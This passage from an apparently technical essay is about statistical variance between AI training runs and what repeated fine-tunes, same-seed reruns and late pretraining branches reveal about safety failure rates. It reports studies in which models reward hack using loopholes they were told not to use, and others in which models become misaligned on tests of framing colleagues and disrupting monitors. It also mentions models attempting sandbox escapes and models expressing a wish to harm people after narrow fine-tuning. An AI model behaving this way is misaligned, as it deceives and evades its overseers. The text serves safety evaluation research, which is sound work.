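Here a is the distance of the recipe's average from the overall mean, b is the distance of this base model's average from its recipe's average, and c is the distance of this particular fine-tune from its base model's average. If the three parts are independent, their variances add:

τ² = τ_recipe² + τ_pre² + τ_post².

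The last two terms sum to τ_seed², the variance between complete runs of one recipe. Statisticians call this design nested because each fine-tune belongs to one base model and each base model to one recipe.

Fine-tunes of one base model share a and b, so their spread reflects only τ_post. More fine-tunes make the estimate of τ_post more precise but bring it no closer to τ_seed. To estimate τ_pre, a researcher can take several base models trained with one recipe and fine-tune each m times. The variance of the base models' average results is then τ_pre² + τ_post²/m, and subtracting the second term leaves τ_pre².

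Repeated fine-tuning is therefore more informative when the results differ widely than when they agree. Since τ_seed is never smaller than τ_post, wide differences are evidence that whole runs also differ widely, unless this base model is unusually unstable. Close agreement doesn't show how large τ_pre is. The fine-tunes may also all differ from typical runs in the same direction. If the base model is, by chance, unusually hard to make safe, every fine-tune of it will tend to fail more often, and the developer won't learn from them that most other pretraining runs would have turned out better.

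For some decisions, only τ_post matters. A lab that plans to post-train a finished base model again with the same recipe can treat the earlier fine-tunes as exchangeable with the next one.

### A test with 150 models

Chang and colleagues measured all three terms for refusals. They started from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, which differ in how their makers chose, filtered and mixed the text. They safety-trained two copies of each of the 75 base models, changing only the order of the examples between copies, which produced 150 models.

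Every model then answered 3,212 prompts, each of which disguised a harmful request. The researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt and used a classifier to label refusals. Each model's profile was its set of non-refusal rates across the prompts. They correlated the profiles of each pair of models and corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

| Relation between the two models | Average correlation |
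|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different recipe | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. A second pretraining run on the same text had almost as large an effect on which prompts got through as a run on different text.

This matters to anyone who hopes that weaknesses found in one model will also apply to another. A subset of the prompts used 91 standard ways of disguising a request. The most effective disguise was the same in 67% of pairs of fine-tunes of one base model, but in only 27% of pairs of pretraining runs of one recipe. When one disguise was 10 to 20 percentage points more effective than another on the first model, the order reversed about 2% of the time on a second fine-tune and about 25% on a second pretraining run.

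The classifier counted 53% of answers as non-refusals, but a hand audit suggested the true figure was about 28%. If it made the same mistakes on the nearly identical answers of two fine-tunes, it would exaggerate their agreement. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models. With their labels, the correlation between fine-tunes of one base model was still 0.156 higher than the correlation between separate pretraining runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The effect is therefore real, but it may be somewhat smaller than in the main results, because the classifier gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers.

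The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained with one recipe. The gap between the two correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which looks like a slight decline with size. When they used the classifier to detect harmful answers instead of refusals, the gap rose with size, from 0.064 to 0.165. I wouldn't extrapolate either trend to a frontier model.

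### The run matters more than its seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the pretraining seed explains why fine-tunes of different base models fail on different prompts. They pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical starting weights and the data in the same order, so only the hardware and software could differ. In a short test of such reruns, the weights already differed after the first step and were about 2% apart after a hundred.

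After post-training, models from these same-seed reruns correlated at 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. The correlation was 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for fine-tunes of one base model. Reusing the seed therefore closed only a small part of the gap between different-seed runs and fine-tunes of one base model. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

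So for this behaviour, a rerun with the old seed is nearly a new draw. Fine-tunes of one base model resemble each other because they start from the same trained weights, and a developer who lost those weights couldn't get an equivalent model back by reusing the seed. (The reruns cover only one recipe and one original run.)

### How much of the spread fine-tunes show

The correlations describe which prompts a model fails on and are unaffected by any uniform shift, so two fine-tunes could have almost perfectly correlated profiles even if one complied more often on every prompt. The variance of each model's average over all the prompts is more relevant to a failure rate. Chang and colleagues divided this variance as follows.

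| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed within a base model | 19% | 11% to 37% |

On these shares, the variance between complete runs of one recipe is 32 + 19 = 51% of the total, and repeated fine-tuning captures 19/51 of it. The standard deviation between fine-tunes is therefore √(19/51), or 0.61, of the standard deviation between complete runs, so a developer would have to multiply the spread between fine-tunes by about 1.6 to get the spread between complete runs.

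The ratio is uncertain. The standard deviations behind these shares, in percentage points on the classifier's scale, were 3.5 for the recipe, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. The 95% interval for the difference between the last two variances included zero, so the researchers don't claim that the pretraining run matters more than the post-training seed for the average rate. If the sum of the two variances is held fixed, that interval corresponds to ratios from about 0.45 to 0.73.

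The shares also change with the prompts and the classifier. The last column below gives the standard deviation that fine-tunes would show, divided by the standard deviation between complete runs of one recipe. The first row differs slightly from the shares above because it leaves out a correction for the classifier's errors.

| Prompts and classifier | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed | Fraction shown by fine-tunes |
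|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests | 51% | 31% | 18% | 0.61 |
| The same, with a second classifier | 23% | 49% | 28% | 0.60 |
| Plain harmful requests | 62% | 29% | 9% | 0.49 |
| Harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% | 0.43 |

With the second classifier, the recipe's share of the variation falls by more than half, but the fraction that appears among fine-tunes hardly changes. That fraction is lowest for refusals of harmless requests, where the pretraining run is clearly the larger source of variation.

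Fine-tunes of one base model show much less of the variation between whole runs on individual prompts than on averages over many prompts. The pretraining run accounted for about 16% of the variation in a single model's profile and the post-training seed for 1.5%, so the standard deviation among fine-tunes is √(1.5/17.7), or 0.29, of that among whole runs. Many differences between pretraining runs probably cancel in an average over thousands of varied prompts, while a new post-training seed seems mostly to make a model slightly more or less cautious across prompts. Repeated fine-tuning is therefore likely to be a worse substitute for repeating the whole run when the failure is narrower.

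Suppose the fine-tunes of one base model have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log-odds of some rare failure, and that the ratios from the refusal study apply here. Nobody has shown that they do, since the study measured a common failure in small models.

| Next model | Standard deviation of log-odds | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | 0.50 | 2.3 |
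| A complete new run of the same recipe | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| A run on a different data recipe | 1.15 | 6.6 |
| A complete new run, using the single-prompt ratio of 0.29 | 1.72 | 17 |

Fine-tunes are also a poor way to learn a recipe's average failure rate. The average rates of two fine-tunes of one base model have a correlation of 32/51, or 0.63. By the formula for related runs, ten such fine-tunes give as much information about the recipe's average as 1.5 independent runs, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1.6.

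They still have a supporting role when several base models are available. Let r be the cost of pretraining divided by the cost of post-training. The most efficient number of fine-tunes per base model for estimating a recipe's average is then

m = √(r × τ_post² / τ_pre²).

With the costs and variances in this study, m is about 4. Doing the same calculation at frontier scale would require the developer's own costs and at least two base models to estimate τ_pre.

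### Changes to the post-training data

The recipe's 49% share covers only differences in the pretraining text. All 150 models had the same post-training recipe, which labs normally revise between models.

Chang and colleagues tested such a revision on three base models from one recipe, replacing the safety examples with an equal number from other public sources. The average rate of non-refusal fell from 49% to 25% on the classifier's scale. This 24-point drop is about seven times the standard deviation across the 25 pretraining recipes.

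Changing the safety data also changed which prompts got through. Two models built on one base model, but with different safety data, had a correlation of only 0.558. The drop was concentrated on prompts from a collection whose training examples had been among those removed, where the correlation was 0.39. On the other prompts it was 0.821, slightly higher than the 0.773 for two pretraining runs with the same safety data. The base model's influence therefore mostly disappeared on prompts from that collection but persisted on the rest.

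A lab that releases several models on one base model usually changes more than the seed between releases. A τ_post measured by changing only the seed would therefore badly understate how far the next release could differ from the last, even without new pretraining.

### Older results on BERT and reward models

Earlier research on BERT gave nearly the opposite result. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reported sizable differences in accuracy between fine-tunes that differed only in their seeds, especially on small datasets. Zhong and colleagues then compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in their BERT models. They split the expected error on each question into three parts:

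expected error = bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance.

Bias² is the error that remains after averaging over all the seeds. The average pretraining variance fell from 0.017 for the smallest models to 0.007 for the largest, while the average fine-tuning variance rose from 0.036 to 0.043. Across tasks, the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times the pretraining variance, and the ratio was higher for larger models.

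By the same calculation as before, the standard deviation between fine-tunes of one base model would be 82% of that between complete runs for the smallest BERT and 93% for the largest. The comparable figure for refusals on individual prompts is 29%.

Differences in method probably explain part of this. A fine-tuning seed for BERT usually sets both the starting weights of a newly added output layer and the order of the examples, whereas the post-training seed in the refusal study set only the order. Zhong and colleagues also scored a single right-or-wrong prediction per question, so a tiny change can flip the score on a borderline question. Averaging 20 sampled answers reduces the effect of such changes.

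Whether fine-tunes can stand in for new runs may also depend on the behaviour being measured. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy on the task that fine-tuning taught. But on gender stereotypes, which fine-tuning did not target, the MultiBERTs outlier remained an outlier after repeated fine-tuning. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar with reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training. Groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds gave better results than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, though neither kind of group stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the reward models shared.

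These results could mean that fine-tuning seeds matter most for what the fine-tuning directly teaches, while the pretraining run matters most for how a model behaves where the fine-tuning data gives little guidance. If so, unusual safety failures would depend mainly on the pretraining run. But the evidence comes from a handful of studies with very different methods, none of which set out to test this idea.

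### Post-training can vary a great deal by itself

The post-training in the refusal study was fairly stable, but other kinds are not. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chat models on two sets of harmless instructions, five times each with different seeds. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled. Fine-tuning always raised this share, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five fine-tunes of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

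That range is about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 if the five draws are normal. Some of that spread is probably noise from sampling the answers, and a case picked for being extreme will overstate the typical spread. Still, the estimate is larger than the standard deviation of about 0.08 across post-training seeds in the refusal study.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a much larger spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a large model to reason in Greek. Their three runs differed only in seed and gave these results.

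| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The last column is a failure rate, though a harmless one, and its standard deviation on the log-odds scale is about 1.6. With three runs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 10, so even the low end is well above anything in the refusal study. All three models learned to reason in Greek, so the same fine-tuning procedure was reliable for its main target behaviour but erratic for a formatting rule. A developer who tested only the Greek reasoning would have thought the procedure very stable.

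Two of the three runs scored almost the same, and the third scored far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this more as an occasional failure than as ordinary variation between runs. If they are right, a normal distribution would fit these runs poorly, as it did the pretraining sweeps that had a few outliers.

Reinforcement learning can make even the direction of an effect depend on the seed. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation, reasoning in writing before each decision. To test whether the content of the reasoning influenced the decision, they compared how often the decision changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and how often it changed when they kept only the first half. A positive difference, with more changes under filler, means the content mattered.

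With a reward for correct decisions only, three seeds gave differences of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With an extra reward for depending on the reasoning, they gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average is 0.056 higher with the extra reward, but that gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be luck.

Each of the first three results was statistically significant (p = 0.02 or less) when Mendi and Bent treated the test conversations as the sample. A researcher who had only the second run and one who had only the third would have concluded, with some confidence, that the reward had opposite effects.

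The reinforcement learning runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied much less, so such large differences are not inevitable. The size of τ_post apparently depends on the reward and on what the researcher measures.

The ratio of 0.61 is therefore hard to apply to a frontier model. Chang and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement learning stages of the recipe they followed, and frontier developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning. If that adds a lot of random variation, τ_post is a larger part of τ_seed, and repeating post-training would capture more of the total. But a long reinforcement learning stage is expensive to repeat, which removes much of the reason for using fine-tunes as proxy runs. A developer who repeats only a short final stage misses the variation from both pretraining and the earlier reinforcement learning.

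### Branching late in pretraining

Another substitute, which takes less compute than whole new runs, is to save a copy of the model late in pretraining and finish the run several times from there. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* to find out how far they could trust single runs. They repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each time on different documents from the same collection. The three models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On individual benchmarks the standard deviation was as high as 0.9.

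In the study by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, three complete runs of the 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the study's own ten-benchmark average. This is only very weak evidence that late branches agree more closely than complete runs, because the models and benchmarks differ and three runs give only a rough figure. A better reason to expect closer agreement is that the branches share the first 90% of pretraining, including all the chance effects from that period. In the nested model, their spread therefore contains only the part of τ_pre that arises in the last tenth of pretraining.

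Models that agree closely on benchmarks can still differ on safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one pretraining run into several branches for the final 500 million tokens, about 1% of the training up to that point. One branch continued on ordinary web text, and others on mathematics, synthetic educational text or material about safety. All the branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

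The branches refused harmful requests about equally often after supervised fine-tuning, but the preference training then reduced refusals more in some branches than in others. A developer who compared the branches only after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

The two experiments don't conflict. Gao and colleagues drew their three sets of documents from one source, so the branches differed only by chance. Lu and colleagues deliberately chose different kinds of text, so their branches followed slightly different recipes. Their result shows that refusals can be sensitive to a small change at the end of pretraining, but it doesn't measure how much refusals vary when the last stretch of text differs only by chance.

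A developer could measure that by combining the two methods. It would finish pretraining several times on random samples from the planned data, then put every branch through all of post-training. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, each extra branch would require a tenth of a pretraining run plus the post-training. The resulting spread would include τ_post and some of τ_pre, so it should be closer to τ_seed than the spread from repeated fine-tuning is. It would still exclude any differences between runs that are settled in the first 90% of pretraining, because the branches share that part.

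## What if some runs develop a failure and others do not?

Seed sweeps, repeated fine-tunes and late branches all estimate a standard deviation, which describes the variation between runs well if they differ only in degree. But a failure may also appear in some runs of a recipe and not in others, much as two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs became unstable while the others stayed close together. Such runs can still be exchangeable, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will fail. However, the normal distribution assumed in the second line of the two-level model no longer fits them.

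### A normal curve or two groups

A mixture model replaces that curve with two:

logit pⱼ ~ (1 − q) × Normal(μ, τ²) + q × Normal(μ_bad, τ_bad²)

Each run has probability q of being bad, and bad runs have a mean and spread of their own.

Suppose five runs of one recipe each fail on about 0.1% of prompts, and the log-odds of failure have a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs. One analyst fits a normal curve to these log-odds. Another thinks this curve describes only 90% of runs, and that the other 10% fail on half of all prompts. The two analysts would predict very different things for the next run.

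| | Normal curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 0.10% | 5.1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.16% | 50% |
| Chance of failing on more than 1% of prompts | less than 1 in a trillion | 10% |

Five runs aren't enough to choose between the two models. Under the mixture, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five runs include no bad one, so the results favour the normal curve by a factor of only 1.7. With five runs, the usual correction for uncertainty in τ replaces the normal curve with a t distribution, which has heavier tails. This raises the chance of failing on more than 1% of prompts to about 1 in 900, still roughly a hundredth of the chance under the mixture.

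A normal curve also fits badly once a bad run has appeared. If nine runs have a failure rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 2.2. The fitted curve puts 22% of runs between 1% and 20%, where none of the ten fell, and only 1.3% above 20%, where one of the ten fell.

For a finished model, though, a split into two well-separated groups causes little trouble, because testing can usually show which group the model belongs to. If bad runs fail on half of all prompts, five random prompts will reveal a bad run 97% of the time. The mixture matters most when a developer has to decide before training, or when bad runs fail only in situations that the tests don't reproduce.

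### Skills that only some runs learn

The clearest evidence that runs can form two groups concerns skills. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40 digits. All the smallest models failed the longer sums. A separate group of successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that let a model draw on earlier text) per layer. As size increased further, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy grew gradually, while the most common score stayed low at first and then jumped. Someone who trained one model per size would therefore see a sudden breakthrough at a size that depended partly on luck.

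All-or-nothing scoring can create artificial jumps, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure based on each answer's worst prediction error. The runs still fell into two groups on that measure.

They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a real language model with half a billion parameters. To avoid repeating the whole pretraining, they randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did 80 runs for each proportion of questions. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. With 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around that level or higher. The split was not visible in the average training loss, whose distribution across seeds had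 a single smooth peak.

Their third experiment is the closest to a safety problem. The models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fitted both the correct English rule of moving the main auxiliary verb and the incorrect rule of moving the first one. Zhao and colleagues tested 80 seeds per set-up on sentences where the rules give different answers. Models with three layers clustered around 70% correct. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models followed a rule more consistently but didn't all follow the same one.

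A seed sweep at three layers would have suggested that runs of this recipe are much alike. Safety training may leave a similar choice open. If every training example involves oversight, a model that is honest and a model that is honest only under oversight would do equally well on all of them. (This is an analogy. The experiment involved grammar and very small models.)

Whether a run has a skill can also depend on when training stops. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for simple skills in ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Runs that succeeded did so abruptly, at widely different times, and on average earlier in larger models.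 If a failure develops in the same way, some clean runs are clean only because they stopped early, and training for longer would increase q.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also expressed a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning and is more than a loss of ability. Both the prompts and the content of the misaligned behaviour must fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning.

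In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably fine-tuning on insecure code makes models misaligned. They used 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the abstract gives the minimum as 8 billion). They fine-tuned each model separately on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for all but one model. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored its alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code.

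Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds. Three met it with one of their two seeds, and six met it with neither. The remaining model had only one seed and did not meet it. The table shows how far the score fell in the five affected models.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
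| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

All three models in the last three rows got worse with both seeds, and the first Llama result only just missed significance (p = 0.051). Judging from the reported p-values, no model's two seeds differ by clearly more than the measurement noise, so the scores don't support dividing the runs into bad and clean ones. A significance test turns a continuous score into a yes or no, which can make ordinary variation between runs look like two groups.

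Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the fall in score across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that a couple of very large models or differences between model families could explain this correlation. The effect also depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. When they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned on the same benchmark, though its questions about safety and harm overlap with that subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect can depend on seemingly minor properties of the data, so finding no failure across a set of seeds is weak evidence that even a slightly revised recipe would avoid it.

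The runs also differed in when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on code for about 40 steps and looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped at step 20 would probably have found misalignment only in the second run, although both were misaligned by the end.

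In other fine-tuning experiments, the runs show no sign of splitting into two groups. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would produce a less misaligned model. Runs that had learned the advice about equally well were about equally misaligned. This agreement is more convincing because they varied the schedule and not just the seed, but they studied only one combination of model and data this way.

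### When reward hacking spreads and when it doesn't

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in its programming environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used two sizes of Olmo and two of GPT-OSS, and programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes.

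In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models had learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both seeds of both Olmo models learned to use them, and neither seed of either GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misalignment was much less regular. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on documents. The average covers six tests, including the two shown.

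| Run | Average misalignment | "Frame Colleague" test | "Monitor Disruption" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two seeds of each model have similar averages, so most of the inconsistency that Golechha and colleagues describe is between models and between tests. Results on individual tests do vary between seeds, and in both models the seed with more misalignment on one test had less on the other. For Olmo 7B, a comparison model trained without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, so it is less certain that hacking caused the increase. A developer who saw hacking in every run could not have inferred from the hacking how misaligned the models would be elsewhere.

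### How many clean runs are enough?

As with clean prompts, the 95% upper bound on q, the share of bad runs, is the value at which k independent runs would have only a 5% chance of all being clean:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The last column of the table gives the Bayesian probability that the next run is bad, which is 1/(k + 2) if every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs | Chance that the next run is bad |
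|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 78% | 25% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

Three clean runs are thus compatible with a recipe that fails in most runs. The six models that Schreiber and Goldstein found clean with both seeds could each become misaligned in up to 78% of runs. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 clean runs. If each were the size of a run in the 7-billion-parameter sweep by Madaan and colleagues, they would take about 900,000 GPU-hours in total. An analyst who initially assumes that bad runs are rare will get lower figures than those in the last column, but after three runs nearly all of that confidence still comes from the assumption.

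Testing each run on more prompts doesn't lower the bound, except by making it surer that a clean-looking run is clean. If the tests catch a bad run with probability d, the bound becomes

(1 − 0.05^(1/k)) / d.

With tests that catch half of the bad runs, ten clean results give a bound of 52%, and three give no bound at all.

The runs must also be independent. If a failure originates in pretraining, ten clean fine-tunes of one base model count as only one clean run, so the bound is 95%.

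### Models too small to show the failure

Clean runs of a small model put an upper bound on the share of bad runs only at that size. Using 250 seeds per model size, Zhao and colleagues trained models to write out sequences of up to 30 consecutive numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. Models with one layer were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but none could handle the longer sequences. By the formula above, 250 unsuccessful runs put the share of successful one-layer runs below 1.2%, whereas about three quarters of runs with two layers succeeded.

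If the skill had been dangerous, the bound from the one-layer sweep would have misled anyone who applied it to the next size up. The same could happen with emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in models with 8 billion parameters, but they found it in both fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3.1.

Once some small runs show the behaviour, a developer can track the share of runs that show it across several model sizes, but the trend may not continue. When Zhao and colleagues widened their counting models without adding layers, the share of successful runs fell and then rose. The accuracy of the successful runs improved throughout, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the fall.

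A developer can also strengthen the cause until a small model shows the effect. In the MMLU experiment, the model with half a billion parameters needed more than 20% questions in its training data before every run gave valid answers, while 10% was enough for the model with 1.5 billion. More of the relevant data can therefore partly substitute for a larger model. Adding data this way is good for finding out whether a failure is possible and for testing remedies, but it can't show how often the planned run would fail, because it changes the training recipe.

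Continuous measurements may give an earlier warning than counts of failures. With 5% questions, most of the small model's runs had near-zero accuracy, but their prediction errors on the test questions already fell into separate clusters. To get this warning, a developer has to know which behaviour to measure before any run displays it.

Small runs are much more useful when they already show the failure. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to solve, hack or otherwise fail each problem, and how each round of training shifts those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the first step at which at least half of the attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters would be hacks. Across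 eight recipes, the predicted median was off by 11% on average. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an error of 24%, which shows how much the timing varied between repeats.

The simulator needs some attempts from the larger model before that model's reinforcement learning starts. The starting rate of hacking is not enough by itself, because Deng and colleagues found that hacking could take longer to dominate in a model that hacked more at first. Their method also requires both models to use the same loopholes on the same pool of problems, and a detector that recognises the hacks. It cannot predict a failure that first becomes possible at the larger size.

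## Can adjusting for size, data and recipe make different runs comparable?

The usual way to apply conditional exchangeability is to regress the failure rates on known differences between runs. This turns the second line of the two-level model into

logit pⱼ = μ + βxⱼ + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τᵤ²).

Here xⱼ is something the analyst knows about run j, such as the logarithm of its size, and β is the effect of xⱼ on the log-odds of failure. The residual uⱼ is whatever xⱼ doesn't explain. Only the residuals need to be exchangeable, so small and large runs can both help estimate τᵤ. If x is the base-10 logarithm of size and β is −0.7, the predicted rate of a rare failure roughly halves with each tenfold increase in size.

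Anthropic's sandbox test, in which newer models mostly tried to escape less often, shows how adjustment can help. An analyst with results for the first seven of the eight models could treat them as exchangeable draws, or fit a straight line to the log-odds of an escape attempt against model order. The two approaches predict the eighth model's result as follows.

| | Exchangeable draws | Straight-line trend |
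|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation around the fit (log-odds) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Central prediction | 43% | 17% |
| 95% range | 7% to 89% | 3% to 59% |

The eighth model's measured rate was 0%, below both ranges, though the trend came closer. The trend also reduced the spread around the fit by a third, but the range on the log-odds scale is only 15% narrower because the analyst has to estimate the slope from seven runs and extend the line beyond them.

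### Why frontier runs are hard to adjust for

With one predictor and k precisely measured runs, the variance of the prediction for a new run at x* is

τᵤ² × (1 + 1/k + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²).

The last term grows with the distance between the new run and the average of the old ones. A frontier run is normally the newest and often the largest, so it lies at or beyond the edge of the data. The formula also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the old runs, and we can't confirm that from those runs. In the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, for example, no slope fitted to the one-layer models would have predicted that most two-layer models would succeed.

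Adjustment is also difficult because only a few labs train frontier models, and their training choices tend to change together. If newer models are larger and also get more reinforcement learning and safety training, a regression can't easily separate the effects of these changes on the failure rate. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This does little harm when predicting the next run if that run continues the pattern, but it matters a great deal if a developer breaks the pattern, for example by making a much larger model without extending its safety training.

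A short list of runs also limits how many differences the analyst can adjust for. With eight runs, an intercept and four predictors leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating τᵤ. With seven predictors, the model would fit the eight runs perfectly and leave no information about τᵤ.

Analysts don't know about some differences between runs, because labs keep much of their data and training methods secret and even their own staff may not record a detail that later turns out to matter. These differences become part of the residual, which is harmless if they are as likely to affect one run as another. But an outsider who didn't know that Anthropic had left the alignment environments out of the released Mythos 5 would have treated its residual as an ordinary draw.

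### Small runs as a guide to recipe changes

A developer with too few frontier runs to estimate β can try to estimate it from small runs, which works if a recipe change has a similar effect at both sizes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this for changes in training data. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured each model's loss on six tests. They checked whether the datasets that gave low loss in a small model also did so in a model with 760 million parameters.

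Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the large models, yet their losses correlated highly with those of the large models. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters.

The small models' losses were informative even on tests where their answers were no better than guesses. This could help with rare failures. A small model may never produce a harmful answer but still assign it a measurable probability, and a developer could check which recipes raise that probability. Nobody has shown that this works for harmful behaviour, though. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the effects are equally large, since the correlation could be perfect even if every change of data had half the effect in the large model.

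In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can identify the better of two data recipes. They trained models at 14 sizes on the 25 recipes that Chang and colleagues later used in the refusal study. The ranking of recipes at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

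The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and the small models' scores put about 60 of them in the wrong order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between the small and large models' scores. Adjusting for the small model's score would then reduce the standard deviation between recipes to 59% of its previous size.

Adjustment could help less with safety failures. In the refusal study, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, so adjusting for it perfectly would reduce the total standard deviation by 29%. If small models predicted refusals as well as they predict benchmark scores, the reduction would be about 18%.

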